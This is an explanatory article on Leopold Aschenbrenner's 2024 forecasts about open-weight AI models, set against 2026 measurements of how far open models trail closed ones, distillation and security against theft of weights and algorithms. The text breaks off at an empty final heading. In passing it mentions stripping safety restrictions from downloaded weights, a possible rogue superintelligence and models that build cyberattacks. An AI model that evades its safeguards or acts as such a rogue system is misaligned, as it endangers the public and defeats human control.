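# Leopold Aschenbrenner on open-source and open-weight frontier AI models

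## Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner, and where do open models enter his argument?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born investor and a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On June 4, 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. It argues that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher could arrive by 2027, and that the United States should protect such systems as it protects nuclear secrets. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a side topic for him, but he made three claims about them, at least one of which can be checked over time. He claimed that open models were good because laboratories used to publish their methods, that they would fall well behind once publishing stopped, and that releasing models about two years old would still be valuable.

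He entered Columbia University at 15 and finished as valedictorian at 19, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that went down with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems too capable for people to check. (The usual training method relies on human raters, and a rater who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot grade them.)

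OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He gave his side in Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview that came out with the essays. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do a remote professional's work). He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and he described such sharing as normal at the company. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

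Aschenbrenner thinks another document, an internal memo he wrote in 2023, did more to get him fired. In it he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of its models and methods. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he shared the memo with members of the board and received a formal warning for it. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Goldman said that the security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagrees with many of his claims.

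Aschenbrenner, whose employer had accused him of leaking, was calling for far more secrecy. This is less at odds with the accusation than it may seem, because he wanted laboratories to lock up their models and training methods but thought researchers should be free to share safety ideas. We have to rely on his own description of the document to judge whether it kept to such ideas.

His money now depends on AI growing fast. He told Patel that his new investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, would bet on AGI before the end of the decade, and said, "If that's wrong, the firm is not going to do that well." The firm did extremely well for two years, but in July 2026 chip stocks fell and lenders demanded more collateral. The fund shrank from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion and had to sell its leveraged stock positions to Citadel, a larger rival, at a discount, according to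 Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*.

Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays a Financial Times report of November 2026, gives the fund's earlier size only as "more than $20bn"; perhaps one count includes borrowed money and the other does not. It puts the fund at over $10 billion now, mostly in private holdings, with a relaunch under discussion. An estimated $5 billion of that is a stake in Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed. About half the fund is therefore invested in a company that gains if closed models stay ahead of open ones. The fund opened in July 2024, so this stake cannot have influenced what he wrote that June, but it is relevant to anything he says about open models from now on.

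### Weights, methods and effective compute

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safety restrictions.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" in the strict sense, for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild the model. He classes Meta's Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek and Kimi models as open-weight. Customers can use Claude and the main GPT models only through their makers' services. Few well-known releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.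 Aschenbrenner does not distinguish between the two terms, and by "open source" he mostly means models like Llama.

His forecast depends on published research, which is separate from the release of models because researchers can publish a method without releasing a model. His examples are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), the Chinchilla scaling laws (a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text) and mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network at a time).

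Aschenbrenner calls the methods that laboratories keep to themselves "algorithmic secrets". He told Patel that they come in layers. The top layer is a basic approach that one researcher could explain to another very quickly. Below it are the many details that make the approach work, and below those is the engineering skill needed for very large training runs. He expects China to work out that engineering skill for itself.

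To put hardware and methods on one scale, he counts orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. Effective compute, $E$, is raw computing power, $C$, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, $A$:

$$E = C \times A, \qquad \log_{10} E = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} A$$

A laboratory whose methods are ten times as efficient can train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the series, estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by roughly half an order of magnitude a year. Together, these gains increase effective compute about tenfold annually.

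### The argument in five steps

The argument starts from that growth rate. Aschenbrenner writes that models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027, from a further 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. The two trends alone give 10,000-fold over four years, so the rest would need another source, such as the training cluster of more than $100 billion that he calls plausible. He also counted on "unhobbling", his term for fixes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to use a computer and keep working on a long task. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

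Aschenbrenner himself said the main obstacle was that developers were running out of new internet text, a limit he calls the data wall. Patel objected that the scaling trend had held for predicting the next word of such text, so nobody could assume it would continue once the text ran out. Aschenbrenner conceded that progress might stall, but thought that letting models learn from their own attempts at problems would probably get around the limit.

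Next, AI takes over AI research. With tens of millions of chips, he estimated, a developer could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and get perhaps a decade of progress in a year. He calls this an intelligence explosion, and it would produce superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people. Patel was doubtful because the world has perhaps a hundred times as many researchers as it had a century ago, yet progress is not a hundred times faster. He added that large groups are hard to manage. Aschenbrenner agreed that ideas get harder to find, but replied that if keeping up the pace had taken ten times more research effort over four or five years, automation would supply 100,000 or a million times more. He granted that computing power for experiments would still be a constraint. The dispute depends on how quickly returns shrink as researchers are added, and neither man offered a measurement.

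If progress does become that fast, Aschenbrenner thinks that after superintelligence a two-year lead could give a country the kind of advantage the Western coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when its equipment was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead would also allow time for safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were under control, but a country one or two months ahead could not. Patel objected that inventions tend to appear in several places at about the same time, as the light bulb did, so there might never be a two-year gap to protect. Aschenbrenner answered that even six months would matter.

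Theft would wipe out such a lead, since a rival could copy the finished model as a file. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about an adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion and starting its own, even from far behind. A company that posted the same file on the internet would give it to every country at once. The chapter is about spies and careless laboratories and does not draw this parallel, but the parallel makes open weights hard to reconcile with his argument once models become powerful enough.

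In the last step, the government gets involved, because he thinks no private company can hold off the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. He presented this mainly as a prediction, and told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about it. He imagined a partnership of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the state, something like Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines. Patel asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian rival if it meant putting the most important technology under top-down control at home, and added that nationalization is hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner answered that Congress, the courts and the constitution have a better record of restraining power than company boards.

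### What he said about open models

Open models come up first in connection with the American lead. They help to explain why Chinese developers had decent models in 2024, and why he thought that would change. He returns to them when Patel asks why private companies should not develop AGI on their own, and once more when the talk turns to how the benefits would spread under a government project. The main passages are short enough to list:

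- June 4, 2024, security chapter of Situational Awareness: open models are "pretty good" because laboratories published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier; expect "far more divergence" between them and the proprietary frontier.
- June 4, 2024, *From GPT-4 to AGI*: the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their efficiency gains, and keep their research on the data wall to themselves.
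- June 4, 2024, interview with Patel, at 1:01:49: China has some good models because its developers use open code such as Llama; keeping new methods secret would give American laboratories "a huge edge".
- June 4, 2024, same interview, at 1:36:32: no decentralized community of coders will build AGI, because few can afford the computers; open models are good because their makers use published algorithms or, he alleged of the French company Mistral, secrets taken from Google DeepMind.
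- June 4, 2024, same interview, at 1:53:18: it is "super valuable" for companies like Meta to release models two years behind the frontier, though someone will have to ask whether they help attackers more than defenders.

Aschenbrenner demands that the leading laboratories stop their own weights and methods from leaking, and he expected open models to fall behind for lack of published research. He does not propose a legal ban on open weights in either the security chapter or the interview.

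Aschenbrenner's known position on open models dates from that one day in 2024, and the closest thing to a later statement is a trade by his fund. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model strong enough to set off a sell-off in AI stocks. Graham Duncan, an investor in and adviser to the fund, told Goldman that it had already been following DeepSeek, judged the sell-off an overreaction and bought. The trade suggests that Aschenbrenner still expected spending on AI to grow, but it doesn't show whether R1 had changed his mind about how far open models would trail.

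## Why did he expect open models to fall behind, and have they?

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that many companies had decent models because methods such as the transformer were public, and that the differences between them came mostly from how much money each had raised. He expected this to change within a couple of years because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. He also thought universities contributed surprisingly little, so outsiders would have nowhere to get new methods.

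Aschenbrenner expected the data wall to put open models further behind, because getting past it would take a new way of training as well as more chips. He thought the leading laboratories would find one in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its successful attempts at problems. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. If China could not steal the equivalent for language models, he told Patel, "then they're stuck."

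He also thought outsiders would be unable to pay for a training cluster, which would cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, leaving "two or three big players" in the private world. Waiting for cheaper hardware would not help, because the price of a $100 billion computer would not drop to $1,000 within Patel's lifetime. He expected Chinese developers to fall behind too, since he believed their good models relied on open code such as Llama.

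Patel asked Aschenbrenner why secrecy would stop China from working out the new training method if everyone already knew it was some kind of reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner had just granted that Chinese engineers would learn to manage huge training runs by themselves, so Patel asked why they couldn't work out the method too. Aschenbrenner began with "I don't know," then told the story of Germany's wartime bomb project, which went down the wrong path after a bad measurement. The story shows one rival getting unlucky but gives no general reason to expect that rivals will, and this turned out to be the weak point of the forecast.

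### What a lead is worth

His growth rates put a number on any lead. If something grows by $g$ orders of magnitude a year, a developer that is $t$ years behind has less of it by a factor of

$$10^{g \times t}$$

At his 2024 rates, $g$ is 0.5 for algorithms alone and 1 for algorithms and computing power together.

| Lag | Algorithms only | Algorithms and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.8x |
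| 6 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1 year | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2 years | 10x | 100x |
| 4 years | 100x | 10,000x |

He wrote that well-kept secrets could give a few American laboratories an advantage worth 10 or 100 times the computing power, or more. At half an order of magnitude a year, a 10- to 100-fold advantage takes two to four years of unshared research. The last column is the fairer comparison for a finished open model, because its developer usually has both older methods and fewer chips. By that measure, a model two years behind has 100 times less effective compute, and one three months behind has about 1.8 times less.

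The rates have changed since 2024, so these figures only illustrate the size of the gap he had in mind. A lag of a few months is about what one would expect if nobody kept anything secret for long.

### DeepSeek publishes the missing method

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than eight months after Aschenbrenner's essays, with a paper explaining how to train such a model.

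The recipe was fairly simple. DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ got a reward $r_i$ for being correct and in the right format. The training then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

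Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human-written examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start, mainly to make the reasoning readable. The paper also listed failed approaches, which spared other developers the trouble of trying them.

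This was very close to what Aschenbrenner had hoped to deny China, and a Chinese company made it freely available. DeepSeek did have a large hint, because o1 had already shown that the approach worked. This fits Patel's point about parallel invention: once people know something is possible and roughly where to look, several groups can get there within months.

Lambert's newsletter Interconnects says R1 came from a lab that was extremely quick to switch to reasoning models. It contrasts R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 after steady work on data, algorithms and architecture. K3 ranked third on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. K3 is stronger evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast than R1 is, because a quick switch to one new approach cannot explain it.

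Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the same index when Moonshot put it online in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and Anthropic's next release advanced the frontier again within days.

If Moonshot had been missing years of secrets, it should have needed more computing power than OpenAI to train a comparable model, but it seems to have needed far less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates that Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times higher, though it calls that number speculative. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's general index of capability, well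 within the margin of error. Six months of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate would explain less than a twofold difference in computing power.

### Who releases open models now

American companies have also released open models, but weaker ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, released that July, scores 146.

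Meta was Aschenbrenner's example of a company that gives its models away. According to TIME, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. But Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service, and it scored higher than any open model that month. This one release does not settle what Meta will do next.

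The claim that China depends on American open models is no longer true. It was overstated even in 2024, when Alibaba was already training its own Qwen models. In December 2026 the best American open model is Amazon's Ergo, and it trails the model from China's Moonshot by about three months.

Aschenbrenner was mostly right about the clusters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, close to the two or three he expected. He was also right that the strongest open models would not come from a loose community of volunteers, since well-funded companies build them. He did not foresee that some of those companies would have reasons to release their weights.

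His remark about the $1,000 computer was true but mattered less than he thought, because a home user does not need the original cluster if later developers can fit the same ability into a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### How large is the gap?

The most recent measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which puts it 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

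The size of the lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag will keep growing by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as level if it wins only 5% of the statistical reruns. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months.

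Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

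| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Best open and closed models | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
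| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The one-year and three-month estimates in the first two rows partly describe the same period, because the October 2025 average covers all of 2024. They therefore don't show that the gap suddenly collapsed. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. TIME reported that open models took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind, because he counts from the first closed model with Llama's own score. His series begins in May 2024, the same month he counts from, so he may have missed an earlier match.

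Comparisons that use a single method over time are more useful, and they disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten it had measured for other open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later falling to between two and three and a half months. None of them shows the large and growing gap that Aschenbrenner expected by now.

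The best evidence on his side comes from private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch thinks developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. The headline figures therefore probably understate the lag, perhaps by a factor of two. Even a lag of ten months is less than half of the two years at the low end of his range.

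### Leaks, distillation and unreleased models

Aschenbrenner predicted that the American laboratories would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets," and he told Patel that the secrets probably would leak. A defender could say that the gap stayed small because security stayed bad. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a narrow gap could be attributed to espionage instead of counting against the forecast. Bad security also isn't needed to explain how reinforcement learning spread after January 2025, when anyone could read DeepSeek's paper.

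Distillation is a better explanation for at least part of what happened. A developer sends a closed model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs customer accounts, but not the weights or training secrets that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Even a laboratory with perfect security could lose some of its lead this way as long as it sells access.

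How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. The columnist 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Anthropic strengthened its defenses after K3, and that Chinese laboratories then released little of note for two months. Critics took this as proof that the laboratories had relied on distillation. Moonshot had said that K3's gains came from its own architecture, including a new optimizer and new attention mechanisms (the parts of the network that relate words to one another). The column treats K3.1 Pro, released after the new defenses, as the counterexample.

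That argument is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses went up, and a company can train a new architecture on someone else's outputs. Distillation alone would also keep open models somewhat but never far behind, which roughly matches the measurements. If distillation accounts for most of their progress, the gap could widen once closed laboratories learn to block it or stop selling their best models.

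The other serious defense of the forecast is that the laboratories already hold some models back. Raschka and Epoch both warn that they can compare open models only with closed models that the public can test, and the true frontier is somewhere ahead of those. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind the public frontier, so it would be two years behind the true frontier only if the laboratories had private models about 21 months ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

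Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough check on his forecast. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. The two models may not be equally good, and Anthropic had Mythos for some time before announcing it. Still, restricting public access delayed the spread of these abilities by months, while his forecast depends on a delay of years.

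Open models could fall much further behind in capability, though, even if their lag in months stayed the same. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a single year during an intelligence explosion might bring five orders of magnitude more effective compute. At that rate, a model three months behind would have about 18 times less effective compute, compared with 1.8 times less at his 2024 rates.

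## Why did he want weights and methods kept secret, and what would he still release?

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect both their weights and their algorithmic secrets, but he thought the secrets needed protection sooner. In Situational Awareness he wrote that securing weights "doesn't matter that much right now", because a thief who stole GPT-4 without the methods used to build it would gain little. He expected securing weights to become critical with AGI, when a rival could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion.

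He still wanted work on weight security to begin in 2024, because he expected it to need new hardware and redesigned data centers. Google DeepMind had published a security scale from 0 to 4 and rated itself 0. By his reading, a laboratory needed about 1.5 to stop well-funded criminals or terrorists, 3 to stop a country like North Korea, and 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He argued that if AGI was three or four years away, a late start would force laboratories either to continue with weights that China could steal or to wait and risk losing their lead.

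He thought methods needed protection years earlier than weights, because researchers were already working out how to train AGI. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period ended in June 2026, and DeepSeek had published a working method of its own long before then.

He thought that secrets worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power mattered far more than American export controls on chips, which he estimated raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold. By his numbers, a leak of one year's research would cancel out the export controls. But the comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, because they also limit how many chips China can buy at any price.

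He thought laboratories were making theft very easy. A Google employee had taken AI code to China by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving it as PDFs. Friends had told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper. But he thought laboratories could protect their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of a given breakthrough, and it could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge for years even though an employee could give most of it away in an hour-long call.

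Some people objected that strict security would slow American laboratories down. Aschenbrenner answered that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted it, because America would keep most of its speed instead of losing its whole advantage to theft.

### Would rivals find the methods anyway?

Patel challenged him on how much China would gain by stealing the next training method. If the method is simple enough to fit on a napkin, a good Chinese team should be able to find it unaided. If it depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT, stolen code won't be enough and China would have to hire Radford. Chinese developers also use different chips, so they would have to rewrite some of what they stole.

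Aschenbrenner replied that stealing the weights avoids all of this, because the thief has the finished product. As for methods, he thought a spy could copy the many details that make a basic idea work. Patel later asked whether a rival could get everything by hiring one of the hundred or so people who know the key secrets. Aschenbrenner thought someone who set out to could take a lot, probably including the code.

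This is a reasonable answer on tacit knowledge, but it does not address parallel invention. Patel repeated a story from Richard Rhodes, the historian of the atomic bomb, that Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, ordered Soviet physicists to copy the American bomb even though they had a better design. Patel took this as a sign that rivals often reach the next step at about the same time. Copying may still have saved the Soviets time, which is what Aschenbrenner cares about. He insisted that locked-down American laboratories would be two years ahead, but the only reason he gave was that they had much better scientists.

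### The graphite story

His main historical argument for secrecy concerns a measurement that the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water. In 1940 Fermi, then at Columbia University, found that graphite looked suitable. His colleague Leo Szilard feared a German bomb and asked him to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but he gave in after another physicist, George Pegram, also asked him.

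In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption in Heidelberg, got a much higher figure and ruled graphite out. The Germans went on with heavy water, which Situational Awareness calls "a decisive wrong path" that doomed their project. Aschenbrenner argues that Bothe could have caught his error if Fermi had published.

He took the story from Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and many other accounts agree with it. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and dispute most of it. They give these figures for neutron absorption, where lower is better:

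| Material and source | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Fermi's measurement, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe's estimate, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.15 |
| Highest value at which a German physicist thought a reactor could work | 7.8 |
| German graphite, Bothe's measurement | 9.2 |
| German graphite, corrected with modern data | 7.7 |
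| Best American graphite of 1942, corrected | 4.1 |

The Germans had already predicted Fermi's number, but Bothe believed he had refuted it. He had burned some graphite and measured the ash to allow for impurities, but he didn't know that boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, escapes during burning. Fermi's result would have warned him that something was wrong, and to that extent Aschenbrenner is right. But Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found the boron just a few months later. In its February 1942 review, the German Army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to make.

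Park and colleagues think the Army was right. American manufacturers made graphite from an exceptionally pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke, while Germany was short of coke even for steel. The best German graphite contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American graphite of 1942. Heavy water was also a sensible choice. A German calculation gave it ten times the neutron multiplication of carbon, and Szilard himself had suggested in 1939 that it might be preferred until better data on carbon came in.

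The choice of moderator may not have decided the outcome. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker argues that Germany had no Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not expect a bomb in time for the war. Historians generally think the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists support him.

Aschenbrenner told this story when Patel asked why China could not work out the next method for itself, and it is a good example of parallel discovery. Fermi and Bothe burned their graphite within two weeks of each other in January 1941, and both found less impurity in the ash than they expected. Szilard and Hanle then separately suspected that boron had escaped. The Americans got ahead because they had better raw material, which in AI is closer to better chips than to better secrets.

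### How well could a laboratory keep its methods secret?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organization RAND, gives a more careful answer. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal a laboratory's methods. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and people's heads. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

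The report sets out five levels of protection, each of which builds on the one before:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
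| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the problem "not intractable" and think most leading laboratories may already take many of the measures at the lowest levels. They consider complete isolation of methods extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect that a laboratory might need government help to reach the top two levels. Even then, they say only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to work. It could also slow work by far more than 10%, because nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

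Security also can't stop rivals from making the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending partly on how soon someone else finds them. They name reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because when OpenAI put o1 on sale, it gave rivals a hint of the kind of breakthrough he wanted to keep secret.

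He has a better case for protecting the many small improvements that can't be seen in a product, such as a more efficient way to prepare training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains, while stolen weights provide one model. But weights can be used immediately, and a method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods laboratories should share.

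### From theft to deliberate release

Some of Aschenbrenner's reasons for guarding weights against theft apply equally to weights that a company publishes, since anyone can download them. He warns that a terrorist group or rogue state with the weights could get around any safety measures, and that weapons invented by superintelligence would spread to dozens of such states.

Aschenbrenner explicitly opposes publishing the weights of a superintelligence in a footnote to *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on a government AI program. He writes that if companies open-sourced everything, China would have free access to American superintelligence and could use its greater building capacity to take over the world. Rogue states and terrorists would get what he calls "super-WMDs".

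The footnote is about superintelligence, so applying it to the strongest models of 2026 takes an inference. Aschenbrenner was relaxed about GPT-4's weights and terrified about those of an automated researcher, but he never said at what point between the two a release becomes unacceptable.

Theft and release also differ in who benefits. A thief can keep a model to itself, while a public release also reaches people who could use it for defense and lets everyone see what their rivals have. Aschenbrenner does not weigh those benefits in the footnote. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal part of how their developer made them, so a release can also expose some of a laboratory's secrets.

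### Would a two-year delay make release safe?

In the same footnote, he endorsed another kind of open source, in which companies release models "that lag a couple years behind" so that the benefits spread widely. He made the same point in his "super valuable" remark to Patel, provided such models do not tip the offense-defense balance toward attackers. He also allowed for limits on the most dangerous uses, such as a ban on private companies selling extreme weapons.

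His own timeline shows why that condition matters more than the delay. In Situational Awareness, he expects the intelligence explosion to be underway by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. Under a two-year delay, a laboratory that built an automated AI researcher in 2027 could publish its weights in 2029. American laboratories might be far enough ahead by then to keep most of their lead after the release. But any government with enough chips could use the model to start its own intelligence explosion, and could skip whatever precautions the Americans had taken. The weights of a superintelligence finished in 2030 could be published in 2032, and anyone able to run it could then ask it to design weapons.

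Delaying a model's release protects a lead but does not make the model harmless. Aschenbrenner accepts this point about nuclear weapons, writing in a note to the security chapter that countries try hard to keep them from rogue states even though the established powers would still be ahead.

He could answer that defenses improve during the delay. He told Patel that AI might at first let an attacker create a thousand synthetic viruses, too many to defend against one by one, until somebody finds a universal defense. But then the delay should last as long as the defense takes to develop, which could be ten years for one model and no time for another. He doesn't propose a test for when defenses are ready or say who would apply it.

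The limits on dangerous uses also have a problem, because one set of weights may be able to help with both medicine and weapons. Aschenbrenner compares AI with Boeing, which may sell civilian jets freely but stealth fighters only to the government. Those are separate aircraft, so Boeing can sell one without the other. Since he thinks a bad actor can get around safety measures, an AI developer would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights or hold the model back.

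Today's open-weight models are far more recent than the ones he endorsed releasing. Under a strict two-year rule, OpenAI could have published the weights of the first version of o1 in September 2026, but a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro could not be released until about September 2028.

### Safety research and his own essay

Patel also asked whether laboratories should keep alignment research secret. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and Patel worried that China's government could use the same techniques to make its systems obedient. Aschenbrenner agreed that laboratories should keep it secret if a coalition of democracies develops AGI together. He called alignment "often dual use". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it to make models follow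 human wishes, and it also made them much more useful as products.

This conflicts with his defense of the document that OpenAI called a leak, in which he described sharing safety ideas with outside researchers as normal. The two views are consistent if he meant the secrecy only for a later stage. Even then, he does not discuss in his answer that a country without the best alignment methods is more likely to produce the rogue superintelligence he fears from a careless foreign project.

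He knew people in China would read his essays, and told Patel that publishing them was "a tough trade-off". He had held similar views a year earlier but had not written them up, partly because fewer people took AGI seriously then. By 2024 he thought "the cat is out of the bag", and that the United States and its allies could not meet the challenge unless the public understood it much more widely. He said he probably would not be speaking about security if the laboratories could already resist ordinary economic espionage, because he did not want to alert China further.

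Aschenbrenner's essays give a rival laboratory a hint by naming reinforcement learning and synthetic data as likely ways past the data wall, but he says the leading laboratories were already working on both.

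## How have open-source advocates and safety researchers responded?

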